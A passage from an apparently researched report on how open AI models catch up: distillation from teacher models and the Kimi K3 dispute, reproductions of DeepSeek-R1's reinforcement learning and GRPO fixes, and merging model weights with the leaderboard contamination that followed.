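Evidence that filtering helps in practice is weak. DeepSeek used such filtering while training R1 itself. An intermediate version scored 30.4% on hard programming problems, and the next version, trained on filtered outputs, scored 33.2% but did 0.3 points worse on medium problems. The new training data also included other material, which could explain part of the gain. The OpenThoughts team tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none made a significant difference. Only about half of the answers in the s1 dataset were correct, yet the student trained on it improved greatly. Filtering may do little when a student mainly learns how to work through a problem, since a trace with a wrong final answer can still show that.

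Several teachers can produce a student that is better overall than any of them. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another has the opposite scores, so both average 75. A student that scored 85 in each subject would have a higher average than both teachers, without beating the better teacher in either subject. Moonshot used a version of this idea for Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, the company used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, divided by subject and reasoning effort, then distilled them into one. In this type of distillation, the student writes its own answers and uses the teachers' probabilities to see where to change them, so the developer needs access to the teachers' internals.

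Reinforcement learning after distillation has produced the best evidence of a student overtaking its teacher. DeepSeek had trained its students only by imitation and left this further step to "the broader research community". Jujie He, Jiacai Liu and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Skywork AI, took DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The student has about a twentieth of R1's weights, but they reported in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that it narrowly beat R1 in mathematics, solving 82.2% of the AIME 2024 problems to R1's 79.8% and leading by about 3 points on AIME 2025. R1 kept a lead of about 3 points on a programming benchmark.

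The Skywork model also allows a rough estimate of what came from the teacher:

Alibaba's instruction-tuned model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek trained the same base model on R1's outputs, and the resulting model scored 72.6%. Skywork then applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's model and raised the score to 82.2%. By this count, R1's outputs contributed 45.9 points and Skywork's reinforcement learning added 9.6.

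The split between distillation and reinforcement learning depends on the order of training. Reinforcement learning without a teacher had taken the same base model to 47.0%, so the student could have developed some of the ability it got from R1 on its own, with more compute. Most of Skywork's 9.6-point gain also lies below R1's score, so closer imitation might have supplied that part. But a perfect copy of R1 would have scored only 79.8%, so imitation alone could not account for the last 2.4 points.

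### The dispute over Kimi K3

The same separation is much harder to make for a large commercial model whose training data is secret. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He called this "stealing proprietary US technology" (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Some AI experts replied that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also declined to endorse the charge, saying it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

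A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that if the claim were true, the company had trained a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable 5 became public. Raschka and SemiAnalysis date Fable 5's release to early June, which would leave about five weeks. Either period is too short for Moonshot to have built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but could have been long enough to add some of them in post-training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models before Fable 5 came out.

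Other critics pointed to K3's design. A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *正听* (2026), said that new methods of relating words to one another had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. It cited Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who called K3 an original architecture built from scratch. This is good evidence that Moonshot does serious research of its own, but it doesn't settle where the training data came from, because a developer can train a new design on another model's answers.

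The commentary also quoted Lambert, who had written that observers who attribute Chinese models to stolen intellectual property should wake up. Lambert had still credited distillation with much of the open models' catching up, and Epoch AI cites his view that the amount of data Anthropic attributed to another Chinese company, MiniMax, could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He objects to the idea that copying alone could produce a model as good as K3. K3's results partly support him, because it scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's set of benchmarks, which imitation of Fable alone would hardly explain.

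More specific accusations followed in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). In September it linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, which Ruberry (2026) covered in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. At 10,000 fragments per exchange, Epoch AI's figure, taken from Lambert, 23 million exchanges would come to 230 billion fragments, more than 50 times the data used to train the models distilled from R1. The count of 23 million comes from a competitor, and it doesn't show how much of the material Moonshot trained on or which model it went into. But if it is even roughly right, Moonshot was collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale.

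### What happened when access tightened

OpenAI and Anthropic then made their models harder to distil. In October, Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were getting about 90–99% less data because of its new safeguards (Liberty Times, Taiwan, *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型*, 2026). This is a partial natural experiment, because if Chinese developers depended heavily on the two companies' models, these changes should have slowed their work.

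*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, accepted that frontier outputs are an excellent way to start a model reasoning, but called their overall effect oversold and predicted that losing access to them would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories. Kevin Xu, an investor, expected the effect of losing access to vary between laboratories. He argued in Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* that independent companies rely on distillation because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can draw on data from the rest of the business.

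The first reports suggest that the safeguards did slow some companies down. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on the safeguards, according to the Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to Constantin's summary, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Both companies are independent, as Xu's argument would predict, but testing it properly would require a comparison with Alibaba or another large company, which the reports don't offer.

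It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown to attribute to distillation, because a new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect during the same period, on 19 November. Reuters' most striking figure, that the interval between Moonshot's major releases could double to a year or more, refers to the loss of computing power rather than the loss of a teacher model. The companies also still had other teachers. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described a general move to Gemini, so the delays show the effect of losing two preferred teachers and would probably understate the effect of losing all of them.

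Chinese companies also kept releasing models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, only 64 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, though it may have collected the training data before the safeguards tightened. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. Two months of anonymous reports are thin evidence, but they fit moderate dependence on frontier outputs better than either extreme. Those outputs apparently save the companies time, but the companies can still make progress with fewer of them.

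Most academic and volunteer groups, however, can use open-weight teachers. OpenThoughts, for example, used QwQ-32B, which no company can withdraw because thousands of people have already downloaded it. The restrictions would affect these groups later and indirectly, if Chinese companies took longer to release the next generation of open-weight models.

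## Rebuilding reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

Training on R1's answers gave outsiders good small models but kept them dependent on a teacher model. Many groups therefore tried to reproduce the method that had produced R1. Within two months, some had matched DeepSeek's result on a mid-sized model and corrected flaws in its published algorithm. Others had begun to doubt how much models learn from the method.

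### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models, along with code for running them and a paper on how it had trained them. For R1-Zero, the simpler of the two main models, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained base model without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning.

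The DeepSeek-R1 paper gave outsiders the algorithm, the reward rules and the order of the training stages. It also reported that grading every step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers had both failed at scale. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek did not release its training code, its data or the configurations of its training stages.

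A later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* supplied some of the missing details. The reinforcement learning used about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, plus 66,000 general questions. Training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost about $294,000 at $2 an hour, on top of the much larger cost of the base model. The paper also announces the release of the training data, but has a placeholder instead of a link.

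### How RLVR and GRPO work

DeepSeek's method belongs to a family called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The non-profit Ai2 had introduced that name in November 2024 with its Tülu 3 models, two months before R1 and two months after OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's particular algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each round has four steps:

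1. **Sample.** The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero.
2. **Check.** A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek gave an additional reward for following the required format.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

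   advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. **Update.** Training makes every fragment of an answer with a positive advantage more probable, and every fragment of an answer with a negative advantage less probable. A rule called clipping limits how far one update can move any probability.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

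- **Right answers:** (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- **Wrong answers:** (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model can therefore improve only on questions that it sometimes gets right.

DeepSeek had introduced GRPO a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard algorithm before it, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this reduces the sets of weights held in memory from three to two, which matters to a team with only a few chips.

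### Six attempts to rebuild it

The best-known rebuilding projects came from companies and universities, often working together. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out to reproduce the whole process in public. TinyZero and DeepScaleR came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The Chinese company StepFun worked with Tsinghua University on *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, worked with Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong on *DAPO* (2025). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a corrected algorithm called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". The paper came from Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory in Singapore, and two universities there.

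| Project | Made by | Starting model | Training data | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open R1 | Company | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 350,000 reasoning traces from R1 | 52.7 |
| TinyZero | University | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Number puzzles | – |
| DeepScaleR | University | DeepSeek's R1 student, 1.5 billion | 40,000 mathematics problems | 43.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Company and university | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 problems, mostly mathematics | 48.1 |
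| DAPO | Company and universities | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17,000 mathematics problems | 50 |
| Dr. GRPO | Company and universities | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Harder questions from the MATH dataset | 43.3 |

All six published their code. Open R1, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR also released their data and trained models. The DAPO team released its data, and the Dr. GRPO team released its models.

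Open R1 planned three stages: copy DeepSeek's distilled models, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then take a base model through the complete process. Hugging Face declared the first stage complete on 26 May 2025 but has not announced completion of the other two on the project's page. The finished model matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size in mathematics competitions, science and programming, but scored 4.5 points lower on MATH-500. Other groups copied the distilled models equally well. Zhang and colleagues list a model from the Light-R1 project that scored 73.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model.

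TinyZero reproduced the reinforcement learning on a very small scale. Its model learned to check and revise its attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The experiment cost less than $30. TinyZero made the method easy to study, but a model that is good at Countdown has no obvious use.

DeepScaleR combined the two approaches by applying reinforcement learning to the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. This raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 29% to 43%, slightly above o1-preview's, using 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. To save computing, the team limited answers to about 8,000 tokens at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later to 24,000.

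None of the six projects came close to R1 in general ability. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. The fairest comparison is with DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone. By that standard, outsiders had fully reproduced the method by March 2025.

### What they found that DeepSeek had not published

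The ByteDance team's first run with GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result with the same base model. Other groups had similar trouble, and *DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. The team then made five changes, one after another:

| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO as first run | | 30 |
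| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning loses marks for being long | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | Answers become nearly identical | 38 |
| Increase the penalty gradually near the length limit | A sudden penalty confuses the model | 41 |
| Give every fragment equal weight | Long answers have too little influence | 42 |
| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | These questions teach nothing | 50 |

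The final run needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's, but the saving in computing may have been smaller, because the last change makes the model write extra answers to replace the discarded ones. ByteDance also trained its model only on mathematics, which probably helped on a mathematics test, while DeepSeek's training included programming and science.

The clipping change shows how a small detail can hold a model back. ByteDance raised the upper limit from the usual 20% to 28%. With a 20% limit, a fragment with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 in one update, while a fragment at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. Common ideas therefore quickly take over before unusual ones can become much more likely.

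DeepSeek apparently knew about this already. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used a clipping setting of 10, which lets a probability grow elevenfold, and warns that a low setting can make the model worse. It credits the idea to Zhibin Gou, a DeepSeek employee. ByteDance probably rediscovered the fix independently, and it was new to the public.

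*Open-Reasoner-Zero* found that a simpler recipe was enough. The team went back to plain PPO and removed the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. Their model narrowly beat DeepSeek's Qwen experiment on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the training steps. The ByteDance and Singapore teams also dropped the penalty, which saves the memory needed for a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek had kept a weak version of the penalty and updated the reference copy every 400 steps.

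Liu and colleagues found two biases in the GRPO formula itself:

- **Length.** GRPO divides each answer's influence by its length. If one wrong answer has 100 fragments and another has 1,000, each fragment of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. The model can therefore soften its punishment by making wrong answers longer.
- **Difficulty.** Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In a group of eight, it doubles the advantages if four answers are right and triples them if only one is.

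Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. It matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy while producing shorter wrong answers. The team's model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems, after 27 hours of training on eight A100 chips.

DeepSeek had presented the steady growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argued that the formula's length bias could explain some of this growth. Other researchers found much the same flaw at about the same time. Both DAPO and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero's method to various open base models, replaced the average within each answer with an average over all the fragments in the group.

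These corrections are the strongest candidates for a community contribution in this area. The French developer Mistral adopted a very similar list of changes for Magistral, its first reasoning model, in June 2025. But the credit belongs largely to companies. ByteDance, StepFun and Sea all took part in the main algorithmic work, and 11 of the 16 public RLVR datasets that Zhang and colleagues list came from companies.

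### Does the training add new abilities?

RLVR rewards answers that the model has already produced. This might teach the model to solve new problems, or only make it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell which happens by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. By this measure the model can already solve the problem, even though it nearly always fails on a single try.

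DeepSeek noticed the issue before R1. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer more likely to be right but didn't raise pass@k. The paper concluded that the training seemed to promote correct answers the model could already give rather than improve its "fundamental capabilities".

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Distilled models didn't show this pattern, which suggests that a teacher model can pass on ways of reasoning that the student lacked.

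Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could occasionally solve before. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 5% chance of solving each of two problems before training, then solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

- **Before:** average pass@1 is 5%, and average pass@64 is 96%.
- **After:** average pass@1 is 45%, and average pass@64 is 50%.

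The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it no longer generates approaches that would occasionally have solved the second problem.

### Are the gains real?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) questioned the scores themselves. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, they retested many of the new models under the same conditions and found that scores changed with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. Most gains from reinforcement learning were modest, while those from imitating reasoning traces held up better.

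AIME is especially unreliable because each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead of 1.1 points over DeepSeek's experiment amounts to a third of a problem. When Hugging Face retested DeepSeek's student model with 7 billion weights, it measured 50.8%, while DeepSeek had reported 55.5%. Both averaged over many attempts, which reduces the effect of luck but can't make up for the small number of problems. Some training sets also contained test questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Light-R1 team found parts of MATH-500 in several public datasets.

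*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at math even when its training rewards did not favor correct answers. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24, and rewards for correct answers by 29. The researchers attributed the effect of random rewards to the clipping rule in the training algorithm, which tends to reinforce whatever a model already does often. Qwen often worked through problems by writing computer code, which happened to help. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little or nothing for Meta's Llama or Ai2's Olmo.

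This is a serious problem for the replications, because all six projects in the table started from Qwen models. A new algorithm could appear to work on Qwen even if much of the improvement would have happened without it. Liu and colleagues had also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of MATH-500 when given the bare question, but none of it in the format DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A researcher who began training with that format could report a large gain when the model was only recovering a skill it already had.

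In its "aha moment", R1-Zero stopped midway through a solution, wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. DeepSeek had described this behaviour as emerging during reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, though its reflections didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

### The replies

One reply is that pass@k can overstate the base model's ability by counting lucky guesses. Every answer in AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another model also judged its reasoning sound. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead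 of its base model in mathematics even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them, so lucky guesses can't explain all of the base models' correct answers.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Nvidia trained DeepSeek's smallest distilled model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. It improved most on tasks where it had started weak. In mathematics, where it was already strong, pass@k sometimes stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

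DeepSeek addressed a different suspicion, that base models reasoned so well because their training data included the outputs of earlier reasoning models. For the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1-preview, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. On the 2025 competition, whose problems neither model could have seen in pretraining, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on copied reasoning, but DeepSeek gave no pass@k comparison, so the base model might also solve the same problems with enough attempts.

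Together, the studies suggest that short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable, while long training on varied and unfamiliar tasks can add abilities. Reliability matters because a base model that succeeds once in 64 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct one. Tests can often do this in programming, but nothing can for most questions people ask a chatbot. So even if the sceptics are right, RLVR improved what the best systems could do in practice. The dispute is mainly about how much more the same kind of training could improve them.

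### Olmo 3, a reasoning model with nothing hidden

Much of this dispute depends on what a model saw in pretraining, and outsiders can't check that for Qwen or DeepSeek. Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, was designed to solve this problem. Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of a reasoning model with 32 billion weights:

1. **Pretraining** on about 6 trillion fragments of web pages, scientific documents and code.
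2. **Further training** on 100 billion fragments of more carefully chosen material, including mathematics and programming, followed by long documents.
3. **Imitation** of reasoning traces, many of them from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
4. **Preference training** on pairs of better and worse answers.
5. **RLVR** in mathematics, programming and following instructions, together with general conversation, which another model graded.

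Because of the third step, Olmo 3 still depends on companies' models as teachers. In the last step, Ai2 used the replications' findings. It started from GRPO and added DAPO's higher clipping limit, equal weighting of tokens and removal of uninformative questions. It also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model and, as Liu and colleagues had recommended, stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

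Ai2 also trained a smaller version with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, after removing test questions from the pretraining data. When it tried random rewards on this model, the scores didn't improve. That makes Olmo 3 a better test bed than Qwen for comparing algorithms, because an increase in its score is more likely to come from the algorithm.

For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 ran the reinforcement learning for another three weeks on 224 chips. The model gained more than five percentage points on AIME and about 20 on a test of following unfamiliar instructions. These gains fit the argument for longer training, but the extra three weeks took about 113,000 chip-hours, about three-quarters of the 147,000 that DeepSeek used for R1.

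### The missing recipe for the largest models

Olmo 3 is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every fragment of text. Most of the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each fragment through only a few of many smaller networks, called experts. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each fragment, so it can store a great deal of knowledge and still run with fairly little computation for its size.

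This design makes reinforcement learning harder. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. Tiny numerical differences between the two can send the same fragment to different experts. The update then uses different probabilities from the ones that produced the answer, which can make training unstable.

Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, used large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models as his main example of open tools falling behind. He wrote in May 2026 that "no truly open recipe exists" for it. He blamed AI companies' common habit of developing open-source tools into better internal versions that they don't share. He also doubted whether partly closed services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker and Prime Intellect's Lab were open enough to fill the gap.

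Lambert's judgement depends on a strict meaning of "truly open". In November 2025 the American company Prime Intellect had released INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, along with its reinforcement learning code and training tasks. Anyone with enough chips could study or reuse the reinforcement learning stage. But Prime Intellect had started from a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai, whose pretraining data is not public, so only part of the training process was open.

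Two months after Lambert's remark, *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters, much larger than R1. A paper at that scale narrows the gap in public knowledge, but Lambert was asking for something that other people could run. The convincing test would be for a second group to repeat such a run using public code, data and settings. The StepFun and ByteDance teams made this possible for models with 32 billion parameters by publishing their code and data, but few universities or non-profits could afford to try it with a trillion.

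## Merging the weights of existing models

Merging creates a new model by doing arithmetic on the weights of two or more finished models. It requires no training, so it takes much less compute than reinforcement learning and can be done on a laptop without a graphics chip. Unlike distillation, it needs neither the models' outputs nor any training data.

Lambert thought a practical way to combine expert models was one of the few things that could let open models win outright. In 2023 and 2024, hobbyists made thousands of merged models, which for a time filled the top of the best-known ranking of open models.

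### Why merging needs a common ancestor

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, even if both learned the same task, because a network's neurons have no fixed order. Suppose one image network has an edge detector as its first neuron and a colour detector as its second, and another has the same two detectors in the reverse order. The two networks behave identically, but averaging their weights makes each neuron half edge detector and half colour detector, so it does neither job well.

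Researchers measure this problem as a loss barrier. They move in a straight line from the weights of model A to those of model B and look for the point with the highest loss, L. *BUMP* (2026) gives the formula:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)), for λ between 0 and 1

If both models have a loss of 2.0 and the loss rises to 5.0 halfway between them, the barrier is 3.0. If the barrier is near zero, every mixture works about as well as the originals.

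Models fine-tuned from one ancestor usually have a low barrier between them. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, and it moves the weights so little that the neurons mostly keep their places. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated an experiment in which copies of an image network share the early part of training, with the same data in the same order, and then train separately. If the shared part is long enough, low-loss straight lines connect the finished copies, though it can still be short compared with the whole run.

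The other approach is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, as *Git Re-Basin* (2022) does. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still describes shared early training and reordering as the two usual conditions for straight-line averaging. In practice, nearly everyone merges models with shared ancestry. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) noted that reordering had been less successful and less widely used.

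### Plain averaging and task vectors

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, instead averaged the weights of different versions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The best version scored 80.38%. An average of all 72 scored slightly less, 79.97%, because it included some poor versions. They then built a "greedy soup". They started with the best version and added others one at a time, keeping each only if the average did at least as well on a separate set of images. The resulting model scored 81.03%.

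The same method raised a much larger Google model to 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. By this report's definition, that is a frontier advance, though a small one on a single test.

Soups combine versions of a model trained for the same task. To combine different skills, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted the ancestor's weights from those of each fine-tuned model. They called the difference a task vector:

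task vector = fine-tuned weights − ancestor's weights

merged model = ancestor's weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

The number λ controls how strongly the changes apply. Subtracting a task vector can also suppress a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of its outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%. When they added the vectors for two image tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned for each task. With eight tasks, the best merged model kept 91.2%.

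### TIES and DARE

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attributed much of this loss to interference between the models' changes. Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. **Choose a sign.** For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately and keep the direction with the larger total.
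3. **Average.** Take the mean of the changes in that direction, ignoring zeros and changes in the other direction.

Suppose two models differ from their common ancestor in three weights, by the amounts below. The numbers are far larger than real changes, and the example leaves out the trimming step.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's change | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Model B's change | −1 | −3 | +5 |
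| Plain average | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| TIES | +4 | −2.5 | +5 |

The two methods agree on weight 2, where both models moved in the same direction. On weight 3, model A made no change, so a plain average halves a change that model B may depend on, while TIES keeps all of it. On weight 1, TIES keeps model A's large change and discards model B's small one. TIES thus preserves at full strength the changes that probably matter most, but model B's skill may suffer because weight 1 has moved far in the wrong direction for it.

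With fixed settings, TIES scored 74.4% on a set of language tasks with the model T5-large, compared with 73.5% for task arithmetic and 59.6% for plain averaging. Separate specialist models averaged 88.8%, and a single model trained on all the tasks together reached 88.1%. Someone with the training data would therefore get much better results by training one model than by merging several.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, reduced interference with a different method, DARE ("drop and rescale"). It deletes a random share p of each model's changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, a change of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01, so its average is still 0.001. Because each neuron adds up the effects of many weights, the errors largely cancel. Two models would both keep a change to the same weight only 1% of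 the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the changes seldom interfere.

DARE works only when the changes to a model's weights are small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, but further pretraining can move it by about 0.03. Yu and colleagues tested DARE on a programming model made by further pretraining Llama 2. When they dropped just 10% of the changes from the original Llama 2, the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to zero.

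### Stacking layers

Language models process text through a series of layers, and hobbyists also build new models by stacking layers from several existing ones, which they call "frankenmerging". The stacked model has more layers than any of its parents. Goliath-120b, a popular example, has about 120 billion weights. Stacking doesn't change the weights inside each layer, so the parents don't need a common ancestor. But a layer may receive inputs from a layer it wasn't trained with, and the stacked model often writes nonsense.

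### The boom on the Open LLM Leaderboard

MergeKit, a free program from the American company Arcee, made all these methods easy to use. The user lists the models and the method in a short text file, and the program loads weights only as it needs them. Goddard and colleagues used it to merge Meta's Llama 2 chat model with Meditron, a medical model built on the same base model. One merged model scored 39.2% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, compared with 38.4% for Meditron and 35.9% for the chat model. It also scored higher than both original models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

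Hobbyists could compare their merges on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same six tests on the open models that people submitted. Yu and colleagues' merge, supermario_v2, ranked first among models with 7 billion weights until 28 January 2024. It averaged 75.49, only 0.2 points more than WestSeverus-7B, one of the models they had merged. One hobbyist, Maxime Labonne, automated the process with a program that picked two models at random from the top 20 and merged them, according to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*.

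Many of the high scores turned out to be inflated because models had trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. In a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, users traced one chain of models:

- Nectar, a public training dataset, included questions from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests.
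- A developer trained LeoScorpius-7B on Nectar.
- Another merged LeoScorpius-7B into trinity-v1.
- Someone else built go-bruins-v2.1.1 on trinity-v1.
- GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B included go-bruins-v2.1.1.

A Hugging Face employee tested the models users had reported and confirmed that they were contaminated. Merging made the problem worse because people chose the highest-scoring models as parents, which were often contaminated. At one point, according to MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, every 7-billion-weight model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated.

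The scores also improved very unevenly. In *Brainstorming*, a thread that xxyyy123 started, one user compared Mistral 7B, the ancestor of many of these merges, with its best descendant on each test. The best descendants scored 35.3 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 30.6 higher on TruthfulQA, but only 1.1 higher on MMLU. Some of the gain in mathematics was probably real, since practice problems can teach a skill. But a large general improvement should also have raised the MMLU score.

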